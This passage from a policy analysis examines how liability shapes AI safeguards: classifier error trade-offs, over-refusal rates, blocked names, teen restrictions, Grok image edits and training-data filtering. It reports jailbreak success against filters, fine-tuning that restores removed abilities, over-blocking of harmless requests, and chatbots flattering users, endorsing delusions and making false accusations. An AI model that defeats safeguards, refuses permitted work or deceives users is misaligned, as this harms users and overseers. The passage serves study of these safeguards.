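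Stacking filters has a similar drawback. In tests reported in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), one small prompt filter cut successful attacks on a model by 54% and the model's usefulness by 0.8%. Three filters together cut attacks by 94.2% and usefulness by 9.9%. Adding a fourth increased those reductions by 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points, to 95.4% and 11.5%.

A provider can avoid some of this trade-off with a more accurate classifier, which reduces both kinds of error, though it may cost more to run.

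### Measured error rates and running costs

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its classifiers, which are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The figures therefore show what filters can achieve, but not how a company responds to the threat of having to pay damages.

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier on prompts and another on answers, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to defeat Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

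*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage replacement that needs less computation. A *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces, screens all the traffic. Only suspicious exchanges go to a second check, which needs more computation and considers the question and answer together. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there leads to the second check rather than a refusal. In an earlier version, which used a small classifier instead of the probe, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

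Over a month of Claude traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, and Anthropic estimates that it requires roughly 1% more computing. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious weakness. The newer system has therefore eased the trade-off for this narrow subject. But a provider may also need filters for lyrics, defamation and self-harm, and each filter adds errors. Ten filters with the same error rate would wrongly block about 0.5% of harmless requests if each flagged different ones, the same rate as the looser filter in the example.

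Other developers have taken a similar approach. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe at Google that passes uncertain cases to a full language model. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, the probe passes on about 8% of traffic, and the combination performs better than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The Gemini paper found that passing on too many cases made the results worse, though it warns that the error bars of most configurations overlap. OpenAI also uses fast classifiers to decide what its slower safety model should assess. *Exstill* notes that OpenAI sometimes runs the slower model in parallel to avoid delay. A user may then see a defamatory sentence before the check finishes.

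A filter with a low average error rate can still wrongly block many questions from specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first version, reports that this version wrongly flagged 1.50% of questions from a general chemistry test and 26.05% from a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while stopping as many attacks. *BioFirewall* (2026) found a similar difference between two Claude models on biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless ones, while Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxin sequences (76.4%) but only 6.6% of harmless ones.

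Standard tests now miss much over-blocking. They mostly use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on thousands of such questions and found that the older tests are nearly saturated, so they can no longer distinguish between good models.

Published error rates also depend on what researchers count. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audited a filter against malicious instructions hidden in data. The filter's false-positive rate in the same run was 11.70% or 1.51%, depending on how the auditors counted its decisions, and neither figure shows that it sent 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on 141 biology prompts, counts a block by the provider's filter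 as a refusal. That reflects the user's experience, but it does not show whether the filter or the model needs correcting.

A provider with an accurate classifier may still choose to block too much. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions across all subjects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By 7 August the company had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology questions diverted by about 85%. It still blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model was better at hacking. The August change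 suggests that user frustration restrains over-blocking, at least in a company that competes for subscribers.

Sending a question to a weaker model also makes the filter's mistakes less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. This works for questions that call for dangerous expertise, which the weaker model may not have. It would work poorly against defamation, since a weaker model is probably at least as likely to claim falsely that someone was arrested.

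### Evidence from copyright takedowns

Experience under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US statute, offers evidence of how companies behave when they have to pay for content they fail to block but not for content they block wrongly. The law lets an online service avoid damages for users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a valid notice and meets some other conditions. A service that ignores a notice risks a lawsuit, but it usually loses very little by removing material wrongly.

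The main study is Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. For one part of it, the team examined about 1,800 of the 108 million removal requests that Google Search received over six months of 2013, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*. They judged 28% of the requests questionable, and Google was acting on 97.5% of all requests, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. If that rate held for the sample, Google would have acted on about nine in ten of the questionable requests even if every request it turned down was questionable. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders made even more mistakes than automated ones on average, but that automation had made meaningful human review difficult or impossible.

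The 28% figure counts questionable requests, some of which may have been valid, so it is not a rate of wrongful removal. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices mostly went to Google and cannot represent all takedown requests. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) adds that many researchers in this field have a particular interest in free expression, and that little comparable work examines services that fail to remove unlawful material. These objections fairly limit how widely the finding applies, but they don't undermine the narrower point that Google granted nearly all the removal requests it received.

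The comparison between takedown notices and chatbot filters fails in several ways. A notice identifies a particular item and comes from someone who claims to own it, whereas a filter acts on a prediction before anyone has complained. Most of the notices in the study were apparently sound, but about 98% of the looser filter's blocks in the example were mistakes, so filters could over-block much more than notices do. However, a chatbot company has more reason to avoid mistakes, because it is refusing its own customer, while a search engine loses almost nothing by dropping one link. The company can also retrain its filter, whereas Google could not control the people who sent it bad notices. The DMCA lets an uploader contest a removal from a hosting service through a counter-notice. A chatbot user has no equivalent right, but can rephrase the question or try a competitor.

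Experience with takedowns is a closer guide to matching filters. The Kluwer Copyright Blog (2018) argues that automated systems make sense for unambiguous pirated copies but struggle where a decision needs human judgement. A few lines of a song quoted in a review would need that judgement, while a full set of lyrics usually would not.

### The lyrics guardrails in Concord v. Anthropic

In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced them for users. They asked for a preliminary injunction that would, among other things, require Anthropic to keep its existing filters, which the parties call guardrails. The two sides settled that part of the request, and Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement on 2 January 2025.

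The *Stipulation and Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) requires Anthropic to maintain its guardrails on existing models and apply consistent guardrails to text input and output in new models and products. Anthropic may change them if doing so does not materially reduce their effectiveness. If the publishers report a failure in writing, Anthropic must investigate and either explain when and how it will fix the problem or say clearly that it won't. The publishers can then go back to the judge. Anthropic admitted no fault. The agreement does not specify how the guardrails work or set a maximum error rate.

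This is good evidence that litigation can keep a filter in place, but weaker evidence that it creates one, since the guardrails existed before the agreement and, by the publishers' own account, some predate the lawsuit. The agreement also has the same imbalance as the error arithmetic. The publishers can report every miss, but nobody represents a songwriter whom Claude refuses to help with her own lyrics. Anthropic may make the guardrails as strict as it likes and risks a dispute only if it loosens them.

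Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* reports that in March 2025 Lee refused the rest of the injunction, which would have kept the lyrics out of future training, because money could compensate for any harm. She also dismissed the claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers had not shown that any user had infringed or that Anthropic knew or should have known of it.

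The publishers then cited the guardrails as evidence of knowledge in a revised claim for *contributory infringement*, which requires that a defendant knew of somebody else's infringement and helped or encouraged it. They alleged that Anthropic learned of specific prompts each time the guardrails detected a request for lyrics, and that it had studied cases in which the guardrails failed. In the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), Lee held that these allegations, if true, were enough to infer actual knowledge. Anthropic denies them and can contest them later in the case.

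The allegation about failures seems the most damaging. When a guardrail works, the user gets no lyrics, so a record of the block does not by itself show infringement. A study of failures, however, may identify copies that users actually received. Companies need such studies to improve their filters, but if courts treat them as proof of knowledge, companies will have more reason to avoid learning about failures. That would not be a good reason to drop the filter altogether, because a company can be liable for its own copying without knowing about it.

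In April 2026 Anthropic asked Lee to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing in part that users cause any lyric outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). Lee heard arguments on 21 October without ruling (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics*, 2026). At another hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). If she accepts that users make the copies, the publishers' claim over outputs will depend more on whether Anthropic is responsible for what its users do, and the guardrail records will matter more as evidence of what the company knew.

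## Refusing whole subjects, named people or groups of users

A filter that scores answers one at a time allows most answers on a subject. A company can also make the model refuse a whole category of requests, even when the answer would be harmless. The category might be requests that mention a particular man, requests about suicide, or all requests from users under 18.

Refusing a whole subject or group of users is crude, but the results are easier to predict. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that developers do not know at any precise level why a model chooses certain words over others. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the passage as a difficulty for lawsuits over defective design. For the same reason, engineers can't be sure that a model will respond well to a distressed teenager,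 but they can usually prevent the conversation.

| Product and category | Harm or first complaint | First lawsuit | Product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Brian Hood's name | March 2023 | Threatened, never filed | By mid-2023 |
| Character.AI, under-18s | February 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024, November 2025 |
| ChatGPT, under-18s | April 2025 | August 2025 | September 2025, January and August 2026 |
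| Grok, images of real people | December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 9 and 14 January 2026 |

These dates can rule out a lawsuit as the cause of a change but can't prove it was, because a change that follows a lawsuit may also follow a news report, a regulator's letter, or the death that led the family to sue.

### Names that ChatGPT would not produce

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found five more names that caused the error: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. An Ars Technica report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, traced the errors to a hard-coded filter that halts the output whenever a listed name appears. 404 Media got the same error by typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt. The filter applied regardless of the sentence's content or which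 David Mayer the user meant.

Hood's case is the best evidence that OpenAI blocked the names because of liability. ChatGPT claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor who had exposed corporate misconduct, had gone to prison for bribery. He gave OpenAI 28 days to correct this or face a defamation suit. According to eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT* (2024), the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica first noticed the block on his name in the middle of that year. Turley, a law professor, had also complained publicly after ChatGPT falsely accused him of sexual harassment.

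The other names are harder to explain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* treats the whole list as a cheap way to avoid nuisance threats. ZME Science suggests another possible reason, the European right to be forgotten, which lets people ask companies to erase their personal data. That would fit Scorza, who sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority. Zittrain studies internet law and had written about controlling AI agents, but neither is an obvious reason to block his name. OpenAI soon restored "David Mayer", saying that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found the other five still blocked.

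There is little sign that defamation liability is producing chatbots that say only good things about people, or nothing at all, as one prediction holds. ChatGPT did say nothing about six people, at least for a while. But in late 2025, Google's tools were still generating false claims that Robby Starbuck had committed crimes, even after he had complained. When Google's Gemma model produced a false accusation, the company withdrew it from one of its services rather than training it to say only good things about people.

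The refusals may have been so selective because of rules that make a company liable only once it knows about a false answer. Under such rules, a company gains most by having its model refuse questions about people who have already put it on notice. A rule that made the company liable for the first false answer would give it a reason to be cautious about everybody, perhaps by having the model refuse all questions about living people's criminal records.

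Even selective blocking can keep useful information from the public. Hood held public office, and voters in his town could not use ChatGPT to look into his record. If a legal threat is enough to get a name blocked, people with lawyers can have their own names blocked even when the damaging statements about them are true. The block was also incomplete. Willison (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, noted that it affected only the consumer apps and not OpenAI's programming interface, so another company's product built on the same model could presumably still repeat the story about Hood.

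### Character.AI and its under-18 users

Character.AI lets people talk at length with artificial personas, many created by other users. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of these personas. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors on the day she filed. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* adds that the changes included better detection of talk about self-harm. Under all of these measures, the company still assessed conversations individually.

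A year later, on 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over the following weeks. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number affected at about 10% of the company's 20 million users.

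Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and to regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company did not mention the lawsuits, but that phrase resembles the families' theory that attachment to the chatbot harms users, not only the worst things it writes. If that theory is right, filtering individual answers could not have solved the problem.

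Liability is more likely to have caused the 2024 measures than the ban. By October 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was questioning seven companies about chatbots and children, and two senators had announced a bill on the subject the day before the ban. The lawsuits probably contributed to the ban, since a judge had let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025, but there is no good way to separate their effect from that of the other pressure.

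Garcia's case never reached a jury. ABC17 News reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed she had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the federal court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. That period ended in April.

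Kentucky sued Character.AI the day after the filing. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first chatbot-harm case brought by a state. Kentucky is asking for at least $2,000 per violation, and the company replied that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for minors, as Legal Reader reports. A ban can help a company's defence, but it does not undo past harm or protect the company from claims about other users. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that had allegedly presented itself to the public as a licensed doctor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026).

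The ban may have hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called it a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company had not dealt with the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become emotionally dependent. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a Berkeley bioethics professor thought the cut-off might lead some teenagers to harm themselves, and asked California to issue a public warning. A family would probably find it much harder to sue over a conversation the company ended than over one it allowed, so liability does little to make companies withdraw a service gently.

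### ChatGPT after Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about it. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. A filter built to reduce one kind of liability can thus become evidence, in a case about another kind, that a safer design was feasible.

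OpenAI published a post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve. Three weeks later, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, by its chief executive (Altman, 2025), set out separate rules for adults and teenagers. By default, ChatGPT should not give an adult instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character dies that way. The model must therefore judge an adult's request by its purpose. With teenagers it would not discuss suicide or self-harm at all, even in creative writing.

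OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) promised parental controls by the end of September. These would let parents turn off the chatbot's memory, set hours when their child could not use it, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (Vaishnavi J, 2025) dates OpenAI's preview of the controls to 29 September. Age prediction followed in January 2026. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026), the company has since August automatically put users into a separate teenage version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18.

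The timing of OpenAI's changes suggests that liability played a role more strongly than the timing of Character.AI's ban does, since OpenAI announced the main changes within five weeks of the lawsuit. But the FTC had opened its inquiry by then, and Adam's father testified in the Senate on the day Altman's post appeared. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to learn its users' ages. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) notes that the company was preparing to allow adult content. Age checks let a company loosen its rules for adults while tightening them for teenagers, so OpenAI might have introduced them eventually without being sued.

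In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined Raine's case with 11 others and paused them all until a judge was assigned. The Raines had opposed this and OpenAI had supported it. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift thought the litigation could last for years. No verdict had been reported by early December 2026.

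Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, following one by Florida in June, and these are also at an early stage. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states' main charge is that OpenAI presented an unsafe product as safe, especially to parents. They say that the age ratings on its app are misleading and that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. Under this theory, advertising a safeguard that then fails can make a company's position worse. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. A company can answer the last complaint by studying its users more closely, but that means collecting more data about them.

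Sometimes a company can exclude one dangerous user instead of a whole group. In April 2026 a judge in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a hearing in May. The man had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend while it reinforced his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not restrict other users, but it came only after the alleged harassment.

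### What age checks cost

OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as the topics they discuss, when they are active and how long the account has existed. Its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, says that the estimate can override the date of birth a user gave, and that an account can switch to the teenage version after years as an adult account. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI treats the user as a minor.

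An adult who wants to leave the teenage version of ChatGPT must verify their age with Persona, an outside company, using a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. This is fairly careful handling, but someone who had used ChatGPT without showing their face must now show it or accept the restrictions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* found that many adults minded the loss of privacy more than the inconvenience. Altman has called identity checks "a privacy compromise" that he thinks is worth making.

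The restrictions affect lawful material. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, and sexual, romantic or violent role play, among other things. An adult novelist could easily need any of these. Teenagers also lose something, because a 17-year-old whose friend has talked of suicide has good reason to ask what to do. Altman also said that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a minor with suicidal thoughts and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities. That could save lives, but a child who is afraid of a parent may stop asking for help.

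The system has also misclassified minors as adults, about 12% of them according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. OpenAI could reduce that figure by treating more doubtful accounts as teenage ones, but it would then misclassify more adults as well. Liability gives OpenAI a reason to do so, just as it favours the stricter of two filters. Kentucky's case against Character.AI adds to the pressure. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the state faults the company for failing to use age gates, parental consent or identity verification.

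### Grok and pictures of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs on request to show people in bikinis or transparent clothing. They had it alter pictures that women had posted, and Grok published the results in its replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

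On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers, whom it could identify more easily. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account there would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. Journalists who tested Grok over the following weeks still obtained sexualised pictures, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

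Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with X's owner, Elon Musk, sued Grok's developer, xAI, on 15 January, a day after the second change. Her suit can't have caused the change, although the prospect of such suits may have contributed to it. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation that could bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. X's country-by-country block is the best evidence that the law shaped its response, because a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to vary the rule by country.

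The strict rule also blocked some lawful uses, such as a swimwear company editing photographs of its own models. But it is easier to defend than ChatGPT's blocking of names, because the lawfulness of an edited picture often depends on whether the person in it agreed. A classifier cannot determine that from the photograph, whereas an accusation of bribery can at least be compared with published sources.

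### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government, so it does not stop OpenAI from refusing to discuss a subject. The First Amendment objection is to courts awarding damages for a chatbot's words, because companies may respond by suppressing lawful words as well. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in Smith v. California (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. The Court reasoned that the ordinance would lead booksellers to sell only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones.

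In Garcia, Character.AI argued that its users have a right to receive what its chatbots write. The judge agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was protected speech. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, goes further and says the judge decided that the output is not protected because no human intended to express anything. National Law Review gives the more cautious account. The case settled, so no appeals court will review the point in it.

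The families mainly reply that they are suing over a product's design. Their petition to the Superior Court of California lists features of ChatGPT that they say foster dependency: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, pressure to continue the conversation, and constant availability. The judge in Garcia treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. OpenAI is preparing to contest product status for ChatGPT, which it calls "a software-based service" in its filings.

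The reply works well for some of those features. A court could require a limit on session length or a way to switch off memory without judging what the chatbot writes. The reply works less well for flattery, because a developer can't stop a model from endorsing a user's delusions without changing what the model writes about them, and a jury that awards damages for the endorsement is judging content. The petition also alleges that ChatGPT failed to challenge distorted beliefs, which is hard to describe without referring to the words it used. Even if courts decide that such output is speech, that would not end every claim, since people can still sue over defamation, which is also speech. But claimants would probably have to prove more fault.

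### Craigslist after FOSTA

Companies may withdraw lawful services when policing them becomes risky, as the American classified-advertising site Craigslist did in 2018. That year Congress passed FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. It removed Section 230 protection against some claims and made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The Senate approved the bill on 21 March, and the president signed it on 11 April. Within two days of the Senate vote, Craigslist had closed its entire personal-ads section, which carried ordinary dating notices as well as disguised offers of paid sex. "We can't take such risk without jeopardizing all our other services," it explained.

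The evidence that the law caused the change is stronger here than in any of the chatbot cases, because of the timing and Craigslist's own explanation. The risk Craigslist acted on turned out to be small, at least in the law's first years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once and that no court had awarded civil damages under it. In 2023, five years after Craigslist closed its personal ads, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law but read it narrowly, as covering people who aid and abet prostitution rather than those who merely discuss it.

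Evidence on whether the law achieved its purpose is mostly discouraging. The auditors found that investigators had more trouble gathering evidence once the market scattered and some sites moved abroad. The FBI also contributed to this by seizing Backpage, the largest such site, days before the law took effect. In a 2020 survey by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, about 72% of 98 sex workers who worked online said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The respondents were not a random sample, so the figures may not hold for sex workers in general.

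Craigslist gave up little revenue when it closed its personal ads, because they were free. Its managers also faced possible prison sentences. Chatbot companies mostly face damages and civil penalties over products that earn them money. OpenAI has therefore kept its teenage users but restricted what they can do. Character.AI, a much smaller company whose main product was the subject of the families' lawsuits, stopped offering open-ended chat to about a tenth of its users. Companies are most likely to drop subjects and users that bring in little money.

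## Removing material from training data

Filters and refusals control what a model does with material it has already learned. A developer can also remove the material before training. Removal takes longer than adding a filter, and if a model is already on the market, the developer has to train a new one to replace it. Removal therefore suits a company planning for future liability better than one answering a complaint.

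The main advantage of removing material from training data is that the protection remains when people download the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The British company Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion with a safety filter that anyone who downloaded the model could disable by editing the code. Editing the code cannot restore material missing from the training data, though further training may. Removal also helps with hosted products, because every filter misses some requests, and a model that never learned a song's lyrics cannot reproduce them when a filter fails.

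Developers also have legal reasons to remove material from training data. Those who make image models have to consider criminal liability for sexual images of children. For copied works, filtering the model's answers would not satisfy the Munich court, which objected to the text memorised in the model as well as the text in its answers.

### How a developer filters training data

To build a language model that cannot recite song lyrics, a developer first has to find the lyrics among billions of documents. A fast test, such as checking each document's source against a list of known lyrics sites, can pick out likely documents, and a slower classifier then examines only those.

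The developer then drops each offending document or *down-weights* it, so the model sees it less often during training. Down-weighting suits documents that mix lyrics with useful text, such as reviews. The developer also removes duplicates and near-duplicates, because models are much more likely to memorise text they see repeatedly. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often.

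After training, the developer asks the model for lyrics and checks that it can still discuss music. A developer that plans to release the weights should also *fine-tune* the model on lyrics (train it further on a small set of examples) to see how quickly it regains the ability to produce them.

A training data filter can make many more mistakes than a prompt filter without doing much harm, as long as the mistakes are scattered. Wrongly dropping one document usually matters little because other documents cover the same facts, whereas a user whose question is wrongly blocked may have no other way to get the answer. But if the data filter regularly mistakes poems for lyrics, the model will be worse at poetry for every user, and the developer can't correct that without more training.

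### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI's image models allow a rough comparison of training with and without sexual material. The company trained the first Stable Diffusion models, released from August 2022, on barely filtered web images, which included pornography and some sexual images of children. For version 2.0, released that November, it removed adult content with an automated filter. It appears to have trained on adult content again for SDXL, released in July 2023.

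In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted what people had made with each generation of models on Civitai, a site for sharing images and adapted models. They searched for images using the terms "nsfw", "nude" and "naked", and counted the adapted models tagged for sexual content.

| Generation | Sexual content in training data | Image search hits | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Ratio to other adapted models |
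|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Included | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x (2022) | Filtered out | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (2023) | Apparently included | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The raw counts exaggerate the filter's effect, because people made few adapted models of any kind from version 2. The ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual adapted models for the first generation and about 930 for the second, a fall of almost 99%. Sexual models fell by 99.5%. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual models, which accounts for each generation's popularity, fell by about 60%.

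But the ratio may understate the effect, since the filter probably made version 2 unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not generate sexual content, and another wrote that it was also poor at celebrities and artists. Kamachee and colleagues add that changes in the model's architecture or in the community's preferences may have contributed. The later rise with SDXL, in the third row of the table, is weaker evidence for the filter's effect than it looks, because Stability AI did not say what it trained SDXL on and its technical report gave no details about sexual content.

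Little in this episode suggests that liability led Stability AI to filter. The company seems to have reversed its policy after users complained, which suggests that it worried more about losing users than about being sued. Most people shown in fake sexual images are not its users, so they had no such influence.

Filtering is also not always enough. Alibaba reported that it scored all the training data of Wan 2.1, its open-weight video model, for sexual content and removed inappropriate material. The Wan 2 family still accounted for 62% of search hits for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of the site, compared with 41% of hits for other video models. The filter may have been too loose, or users may have restored the ability through fine-tuning. Outsiders can't tell, because Alibaba did not answer Kamachee and colleagues' request for details. Of the developers of ten popular open-weight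 video models, eight reported nothing about removing sexual material from the training data, and none reported testing whether fine-tuning could restore abilities their safeguards had suppressed.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

A controlled experiment avoids most of these difficulties. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They filtered the training data for some of the models to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of specialist terms to flag suspicious documents, then ran a classifier on those documents. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

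The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed material, and the researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times longer than models protected by existing methods applied after training.

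Those later methods are improving. Kamachee and colleagues cite one that kept image models from relearning sexual content for up to 2,500 training steps. They also say that enough fine-tuning can always restore a filtered model's ability to generate such content, so removing data makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

O'Brien and colleagues compared similar models trained on different data, so their results are much better evidence of cause than the Stable Diffusion counts. However, their results are less directly relevant to most lawsuits over outputs. Knowledge about biological weapons is specialised and appears in relatively few documents, so a developer can remove it without losing much else. Information about suicide or about named people is scattered across novels, news reports and medical advice, so removing it would mean losing far more other material. Larger models might also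 infer more of the missing knowledge from what remains.

### Harms that need no bad document

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the removed information when it was in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could therefore retrieve and use a document that its developer had kept out of training.

Models also combine things they learned separately. An image model that has learned what children look like and what naked adults look like may be able to produce an illegal image even if its training data contained none. Stability AI's filter for version 2 removed nude images. Removing photographs of particular people would do less, because tools such as DreamBooth, released in September 2022, let a user teach a model someone's appearance from three to five pictures. A few holiday photographs can therefore be enough to make a fake nude.

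False statements are the hardest harm to prevent by removing training data. Google's AI Overviews made claims about the Munich publishers that appeared on none of the pages it linked to, and if Robby Starbuck is right that the shooting conviction attributed to him was entirely made up, there may have been no false article to delete. Removing everything about a person could make false statements more likely, since a model trained on fewer true facts may produce more false ones. A company worried about defamation has more to gain from checking answers against sources.

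### GEMA v. OpenAI

Copying is different because the harmful output depends on a particular source. During training, a language model adjusts its weights to better predict the next word of each document. It mostly learns general patterns, but its weights also encode the wording of some passages, especially those that recur often.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to the law blog TechnoLlama, GEMA's lawyers turned off web search so that any lyrics had to come from the model. They asked for a song's chorus or first verse, using both standard ChatGPT and custom versions told to act as an expert who knew all lyrics. One answer contained 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad", and another contained just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken". Some matches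 were as short as 15 words and came with invented lines.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I (case 42 O 14139/24) ruled largely in GEMA's favour against OpenAI. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the judges found two infringements, one in the model and another in its answers.

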